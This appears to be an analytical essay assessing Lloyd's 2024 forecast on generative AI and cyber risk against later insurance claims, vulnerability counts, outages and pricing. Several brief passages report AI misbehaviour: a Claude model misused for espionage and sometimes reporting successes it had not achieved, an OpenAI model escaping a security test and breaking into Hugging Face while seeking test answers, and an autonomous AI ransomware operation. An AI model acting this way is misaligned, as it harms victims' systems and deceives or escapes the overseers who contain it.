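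Lloyd's points to the Lloyd's Lab as a source of new products. Armilla, which designed its AI cover there, had obtained backing from Lloyd's syndicates and wanted to become a managing general agent, a firm that underwrites on behalf of insurers. Its products pay out when a company's AI performs badly, whereas the report is mainly about criminals using AI to break into systems. A separate product-development course had produced five ideas for insuring AI risks, one of them close to launch.

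### State-backed attacks

Lloyd's reasoned that AI would improve states' cyber tools and speed up their search for flaws, possibly in industrial technology, where an attack could do the most harm. But better weapons need not mean more catastrophes, because a government may choose not to use them. It was fair to leave the forecast open, since that choice depends more on politics than on software.

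Lloyd's says such attacks need a different approach to pricing and aggregation, which means adding up what one event could cost across all policies. In August 2022 it had already told syndicates to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, which are sold separately from other cover, if they started on or after 31 March 2023. At a minimum, the exclusion had to cover war and any state-backed attack that significantly impaired a country's ability to function or its security. The policy also had to set out how the insurer and client would decide whether a state was responsible.

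Lloyd's tightened the rule two months after the AI report. Writing for Lloyd's, chief underwriting officer Turk (2024) explained in *State backed cyber attack wordings* that states may intend to disrupt other states, so their attacks may be designed to cause widespread failure. Turk also acknowledged that some state-backed attacks pose no such danger and that systemic risk has other causes.

The permitted clauses differ in how much they exclude. Suppose a government cripples country A's power grid, and the malware spreads to a factory in country B, which is otherwise unaffected. The strictest clause would not cover the factory, because it excludes every state-backed attack. The next strictest would not cover it either, because the attack significantly impaired a state. A looser clause would cover it, because the factory is outside that state. Some syndicates could also renew policies that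 would pay if the attack were part of a war between A and the attacker, but from January 2025 they could offer this only as separate, explicit cover. Turk also ruled that from July 2024 no policy could be written or renewed without a compliant clause.

Turk did not mention AI, and the AI report does not mention the exclusion. However, Lloyd's had suggested that LLMs could help attackers plant false clues about who they are, and the exclusion works only if a state can be shown to be responsible, which the insurer normally has to prove. If AI makes attribution harder, insurers may end up paying for attacks they thought they had excluded.

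### Two positions on regulation

Lloyd's wanted regulation to prevent the release of more advanced models, but later in the report it promised policymakers evidence for a "pro-innovation" framework. The British government had used that term in the title of its 2023 white paper, which proposed relying on existing regulators rather than a new AI law.

The two positions can be reconciled, since a government could let insurers use AI freely for handling claims while stopping developers from publishing the weights of the most capable models. But Lloyd's never says where restrictions should begin, who would decide which models are too dangerous, or what to do about developers in other countries. The promise is also oddly worded, because it states what the evidence will support before anyone has collected it.

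### Reception

Most readers probably learned of the report from Lloyd's press notice, which gave only the forecast about smaller events. The notice left out catastrophes, state activity and the "pivotal breakdown", and it changed "losses" to "attacks". The difference matters to insurers because attacks can multiply without increasing losses if defences stop most of the attacks.

The trade press mostly repeated the Lloyd's notice. Actuarial Post printed it almost word for word. CIR Magazine's *GenAI reshaping cyber threat landscape* paraphrased it and wrongly reported that Lloyd's had called generative AI one of the most "complex and critical risks" to national security, when Lloyd's had said that about cyber risk as a whole.

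(Re)in Asia's *Severity, diversity, and frequency of cyber losses to rise* (2024) quoted the phrase "pivotal breakdown" under its headline, and Risk & Insurance's *Generative AI Advances to Reshape the Cyber Risk Landscape* (2024) called the release of unrestricted models a crucial shift. The Canadian site Insurance Portal quoted both the warning that "no meaningful safeguards" would restrain criminals and the later claim that governance made massive AI improvements improbable, without commenting on the conflict between them. The lawyer Radmore, in *Lloyd's report*, cited the prediction that attackers' tools would outpace defences as a reason for the rise in attacks, but did not mention the plateau.

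Pinsent Masons gave the fullest response, asking what the report would mean for insurance policies. It expected more attacks to succeed and therefore more claims. It also considered whether an insurer that paid a claim could recover the money from the developer of the AI that the attacker used.

The insurer would first have to prove that the attacker used AI, and which tool. A fake voicemail's file might contain identifying data, but criminals can easily remove it. The insurer would then have to prove causation, which is difficult because the criminal carried out the attack. Pinsent Masons compared this with cases in which courts held gun sellers liable for shootings, but thought AI developers were in a stronger position because AI tools are arguably not designed to cause harm. A developer that knew about a dangerous use and failed to act would be in a position closer to that of the gun sellers.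 The spread of open-weight models makes recovery even harder, since a criminal who runs one at home leaves no account records with the developer.

Proof that AI caused a loss would matter again if insurers excluded such losses. Pinsent Masons doubted that they would, because an exclusion could remove much of a policy's value once most attackers used AI. It also asked how claims involving one AI tool might be aggregated, which could greatly change what a reinsurer owes. Suppose a reinsurer covers losses above £10 million from any one event, and criminals use the same tool to cause 300 claims of £100,000. The reinsurer pays £20 million if the claims count as one event, but nothing if each counts as a separate event. AI developers sued by victims might claim on their own technology errors-and-omissions policies, and could then find that cover harder to buy.

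Researchers and policymakers seem to have taken little notice of the report. Searches of academic databases found no paper that cites it. In a December 2024 chapter, Marshall cited the Alan Turing Institute on AI threats, although the same chapter recommended a glossary that Lloyd's had co-published. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance think tank, cites work by Aon, AXA XL and Gen Re in its study of insuring generative AI risks but does not list the Lloyd's report among its references. That study is mainly about companies' own use of AI, so the omission alone is weak evidence that the report was overlooked. The report contained no claims data or loss model, which left other researchers little to build on.

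## Attacks, losses and cyber insurance since publication

Lloyd's expected that smaller cyber losses would grow for 12 to 24 months after March 2024 and then level off. Insurers' figures since then are mixed, but in most of them the cost of claims per policy fell.

### Claims during the forecast window

The most useful series comes from the *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* by Resilience, a cyber insurer whose clients average about $2 billion in revenue. The report covers five half-year periods and counts every cyber claim a client makes, including the large majority that lead to no loss.

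| | H1 2024 | H2 2024 | H1 2025 | H2 2025 | H1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per 100 policies | 49.6 | 38.6 | 33.7 | 40.5 | 45.9 |
| Share of claims with a loss | 6.3% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| Average loss on those claims | $846,000 | $907,000 | $784,000 | $477,000 | $470,000 |
| Loss per policy (calculated) | $26,400 | $25,200 | $19,300 | $12,200 | $7,300 |
| Part due to social engineering (calculated) | $4,700 | $10,400 | $9,000 | $9,200 | $6,300 |

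The insurer's loss per policy, calculated by multiplying its three published figures, more than halved between early 2024 and late 2025. The figures for 2026 will rise as open claims develop. Hacking accounts for little of the recent increase in claims, which comes largely from lawsuits accusing companies of wrongfully collecting people's data, for example by tracking website visitors.

Resilience stresses that social engineering, deceiving people into handing over money or access, rose from 17.7% of losses to 85.3%. Much of that rise reflects a fall in losses that came through clients' suppliers. These made up 81.5% of losses in early 2024, a period that included the attacks on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, and CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers. By early 2026 they made up 2.3%.

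Dollar losses per policy from social engineering roughly doubled in late 2024 and stayed near that level through 2025. Lloyd's had forecast this pattern and expected AI to improve this kind of attack most. But only two or three claims per 100 policies cost anything in each of those half-years, and the category includes ransomware attacks that began with a deceived employee, so a few expensive ransomware cases could have produced the whole increase.

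Smaller businesses show no such pattern. Coalition (2026), which insures more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, reported that claims were 3% more frequent in 2025 than in 2024 but cost 19% less on average, at $116,000, so the cost of claims per policy fell by about 17%. Criminals raised their opening ransom demands by 47%, but 86% of businesses refused to pay.

Large American companies did worse. According to Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), those with at least $1 billion in revenue made about 10 claims per 100 policies in 2025, down from 15, but the average claim doubled to $4.4 million, so claims cost roughly 30% more per policy. Chubb attributes the longer-term rise in the cost of claims partly to business interruption and to lawsuits over privacy and data breaches. Its small clients made slightly more claims than in 2024, but the average claim cost a third less.

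The insurer Allianz did see a rise in cyber claims and then a plateau, but the rise came before Lloyd's published its forecast. Allianz had 30% more cyber claims in 2023 and expected the number to stabilise in 2024, according to Allianz Commercial's *New data privacy trends help drive growth in frequency and severity* (2024). Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* reports about 300 claims in the first half of 2025, the same as a year earlier, while their severity fell by more than half.

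### Official counts and the part played by AI

Government figures look worse than insurers' figures. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up 17% from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Most of the money was lost to scams such as fake investments, which a company's cyber policy doesn't cover. The count of data breaches is closer to what insurers see. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) reports 3,727 breaches in 2023, 3,204 in 2024 and nearly 4,000 in 2025, which is about a quarter more than in 2024 but only 7% more than in 2023.

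CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week* reported that Britain's NCSC counted 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. This is the strongest sign of growth in the period, though the count is based on how serious incidents were for the country and doesn't measure what insurers paid.

The FBI also counted complaints involving AI for the first time, so there is no earlier year to compare with. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. It calls the figure a minimum because victims often can't tell when a scam involved AI.

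Insurers have the same problem, because they record how an attacker got in but seldom know which tools the attacker used. Resilience says AI has made social engineering more convincing, but says of the half-year's losses that "none of that needed AI to happen". It also says it has had no losses attributable to AI, although it describes a client whose finance chief wired money after a call with AI-generated voices of the chief executive and a lawyer. The bank recovered the full amount, so the statement is true of money lost, even though AI-assisted fraud had reached a client.

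Over the same period, more companies also kept backups that attackers cannot alter, and more refused to pay ransoms. AI could therefore have added to losses even while the total fell. To measure that effect, an insurer would need a comparable group of companies whose attackers had no AI, and no such group exists.

### What attackers have done with AI

The NCSC updated its forecast in May 2025 in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to research victims, deceive people, look for flaws and write basic malware. It expected AI to improve these techniques up to 2027, increasing the volume and impact of intrusions without creating new kinds of attack. It also expected a divide between organisations that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not, and again forecast no plateau.

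In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an espionage campaign it had detected that September. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, though Claude sometimes reported successes it had not achieved. The case shows that a determined attacker can misuse even a closely monitored hosted model, so Lloyd's was too confident in claiming that outsiders could not meaningfully get round such models' restrictions.

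Chubb retells the case as the work of "criminals". Whether an attacker is criminal or state-backed matters to policyholders, because the strictest Lloyd's clauses exclude every state-backed attack. Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's NCSC, said it had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

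Two events in 2026 went further than the espionage campaign. The security company Sysdig documented a ransomware operation that an AI agent ran entirely on its own. Then in July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a controlled security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to the test. Resilience, which describes both cases, found no claims from fully automated attacks in the first half of 2026.

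The Hugging Face break-in was an accident with no criminal behind it. It falls under autonomous AI, which Lloyd's left out of its 2024 report. An underwriter who followed the report's four drivers of cyber threat would not have thought to ask about this risk.

Most attackers don't have a state's resources, so what they can do with AI depends heavily on which models they can download. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Late in 2026 the gap was still months. The estimate is for general ability, and a model can lag further behind in hacking. Still, a developer that restricts access to a dangerous capability probably delays attackers' access to it by months, and Lloyd's was right that the owner's safeguards stop mattering once an equally capable model is available to download.

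### Mythos and the surge in vulnerabilities

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organisations, which would use it to find and repair flaws in important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to the statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026). Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

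Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice. In 2023, OpenAI's testers had found GPT-4 weak at exploiting flaws. The improvement therefore supports the view that the models' limited ability, as much as their safeguards, had held back this part of cybercrime.

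The number of security flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to the security firm VulnCheck. The French technology site Clubic reported VulnCheck's figures that month in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

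The percentage of flaws that attackers exploit held steady while the total number of flaws grew, so the number exploited roughly doubled. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit fewer than 700 flaws from a total below 50,000, and 1,400 from a total of 100,000. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

Lloyd's gave vulnerability discovery its top rating for potential impact, "very high", and correctly predicted that AI would find flaws in bulk. No effect on insured losses had appeared by mid-2026. Resilience attributes 25.2% of its losses in late 2024 to vulnerabilities, or about $6,400 per policy. The loss per policy fell to about $1,200 in late 2025 and about $500 in early 2026, though the latest figure may change as open claims develop. Resilience found no claim involving a flaw discovered by a frontier model. Its vulnerability losses in 2026 came from clients missing patches on devices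 exposed to the internet.

One explanation is that criminals always had enough software flaws to exploit. If thousands of companies leave old flaws unpatched, new ones add little to what an attacker can do. The people who find and report most flaws want them fixed, so the official count of flaws partly measures defenders' work.

But that data stops in June, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and flaws still have to be repaired after they are found. Evan Greenberg, Chubb's chief executive, told analysts in April that AI could find flaws that have no patch yet, perhaps even before the supplier finds them (Insurance Journal, 2026). He also thought Mythos could combine minor flaws into something more serious. Resilience cites an estimate by the security firm Mandiant that, on average, exploitation now begins seven days before a patch is available. Installing every patch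 on the day it comes out wouldn't prevent such an attack.

### Large events since March 2024

Lloyd's also said it was "highly probable" that manageable cyber catastrophes, those without a hostile state behind them, would become moderately more frequent. Several events since the report was published have had many victims, but AI had no known role in most of them.

| Event | Cause | Reach | Known role of AI |
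|---|---|---|---|
| CDK Global, June 2024 | Ransomware attack | About 15,000 car dealerships, for roughly two weeks | None |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty software update | About 8.5 million Windows computers | None |
| Jaguar Land Rover, August 2025 | Attack on one manufacturer | More than 5,000 UK organisations | None |
| Canvas, spring 2026 | Data theft and extortion | About 8,800 educational institutions, by the attackers' count | None |
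| Claude Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | US government order | All of the models' customers | The withdrawn services were AI models |

The CrowdStrike outage had the widest reach. A bad update to the company's security software crashed computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, the outage insurer, estimated that America's 500 largest companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20% of it. The outage fits Lloyd's definition of a manageable catastrophe, which doesn't require an attacker. But Lloyd's expected more of these catastrophes because of generative AI, which played no part in the outage.

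That reason was that criminals who automated their work would sometimes lose control of an attack. The CDK and Canvas attackers do not appear to have lost control of theirs. Each attacked a supplier that thousands of organisations depended on, which gave the attacker more power to extort money. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover spread economic damage to its suppliers, who had nobody to sell to while the factories stood idle for five weeks. Chubb estimates that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion.

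The withdrawal of the Claude models caused the smallest known losses of these events, but it most closely matches Lloyd's warning about relying on a few LLM providers. Insurance Journal reports that the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Businesses that had built the models into their daily work lost them without any attack or technical fault. A cyber policy might not cover the lost income, because many policies exclude losses caused by government orders.

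Resilience expects AI agents to create another route to the same kind of loss, if one unchecked automated change spreads through many companies' systems. That would resemble the CrowdStrike outage, possibly on a larger scale. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose PC Industry's Glass Jaw* mentions recent non-AI near misses involving Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and suggests that actuaries revisit the frequencies in their catastrophe models.

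Nobody can yet tell whether catastrophes have become moderately more frequent. If there used to be one a year on average and AI raised the rate by 20%, an insurer would expect 3.3 events instead of 2.75 from March 2024 to December 2026. Chance alone can easily produce two events or five in that time, and detecting such a change reliably would take about a century of records.

Lloyd's thought a sharp rise in the risk of a cyber catastrophe was very unlikely unless AI improved massively. AI has since improved that much, so this reassurance no longer holds, although no such catastrophe has occurred.

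### Prices and policy wordings

Cyber insurance premiums fell by an average of 11% in 2025 while incidents surged and cover became broader, according to the broker Lockton's *Cyber Insurance Market Update*. Lockton attributes the fall to competition, as new firms entered the market and existing insurers pursued growth. It also says claims from 2023 and 2024 are turning out materially worse than they first appeared, which is a reason to distrust low early claims figures for any recent year.

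Dahl (2026), in *Cyber insurance loss ratio hits new high*, reported a record loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) in July 2026. Part of that could come from falling prices, which raise the ratio even if crime doesn't change. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $50 million in claims has a loss ratio of 50%. If premiums fall by 11% and claims stay the same, the ratio rises to 56%.

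Lloyd's became more worried over the same period. In October 2025 Rachel Turk, who had tightened Lloyd's rules on state-backed attacks, said that rates had fallen from a highly adequate level, but also called cyber a "massive opportunity", according to Insurance Day's *Cyber on Lloyd's watchlist*. A month later Lloyd's warned that rapid growth in cyber might be outstripping the market's capacity to absorb risk, according to *Lloyd's flags mounting pressures as market heads into 2026* (Araullo, 2025).

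By May 2026 Lloyd's classed the adequacy of cyber rates as "Marginal" and its direction as "Rapid Weakening". *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* (Wells, 2026) quotes Turk as saying that rates were under pressure even leaving AI aside. Turk complained that it was not always clear whether underwriters meant to cover liability claims, and asked the market to write clearer policies without waiting for Lloyd's to dictate the wording. Lloyd's was also updating its mandatory cyber disaster scenarios.

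Cyber insurance prices kept falling despite the warnings. S&P Global Ratings saw the decline beginning to slow, but warned that further cuts could push the cyber business into losses. Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, noted that in October prices were still falling while Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, was warning of a tenfold rise in AI cyber risk. An underwriter who believed Dimon and raised prices alone would mostly lose clients to cheaper competitors.

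Insurers have begun to address AI in their policy wording. Beazley, a large cyber insurer at Lloyd's, issued an AI endorsement in September 2026. An endorsement amends a standard policy and can confirm that something is covered or limit the cover. Chubb says its ordinary cyber policies already address AI-related incidents. It advises clients to examine rivals' AI endorsements carefully, which is sensible but also helps Chubb sell its own policy, which has no such endorsement.

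Armilla, the start-up from the Lloyd's Lab, now sells its AI cover with the backing of Lloyd's syndicates. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, thinks more standalone products could emerge for risks that AI creates, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Standalone AI cover may emerge for new risks, says CyberCube* (2026).

### Accumulation or the same arms race

Richard Ford, CyberCube's vice president of engineering, argues in *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one* (Ford, 2026) that AI has made accumulation the main danger for underwriters. A CyberCube report in April 2026 had pointed to dependence on a few dominant providers (Insurance Times, 2026). CyberCube sells the models that insurers use to estimate accumulation, and it released a product for the problem Ford describes, a framework for AI losses, the day before his article appeared (CyberCube, 2026).

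Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer and reinsurer Everest, told an S&P Global Ratings conference in June 2026 that cyber security was in "the same arms race we were before AI". In the remarks Insurance Journal published, he said the alarming demonstrations of the Mythos model involved companies with no defences in place. He argued that criminals could use what others developed but could not build such a model themselves. Phishing might get a little easier, he said, but the idea of hackers using AI to bring down a service like Microsoft's Azure cloud was far beyond any realistic worst case. S&P rates insurers' finances, so Williamson had good reason to sound calm about Everest's exposure.

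Insurance claims so far support Williamson's view of everyday losses. Companies with decent defences have coped, and AI has not produced a visible wave of expensive claims. The argument about building a model is weaker, because people could already download Llama in 2023 instead of building their own. If open-weight models stay only months behind the leading models, criminals will not have to build the next Mythos themselves.

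Ford has the better case on accumulation because it doesn't depend on criminals. A bad update or a government order can interrupt thousands of businesses on the same day, and more businesses rely on the same few AI providers each year. Claims data can't show how likely a long failure of a major provider is, since insurers have never had to pay for one. Everest sells reinsurance, so it could have to pay part of the losses if Williamson is wrong about Azure.
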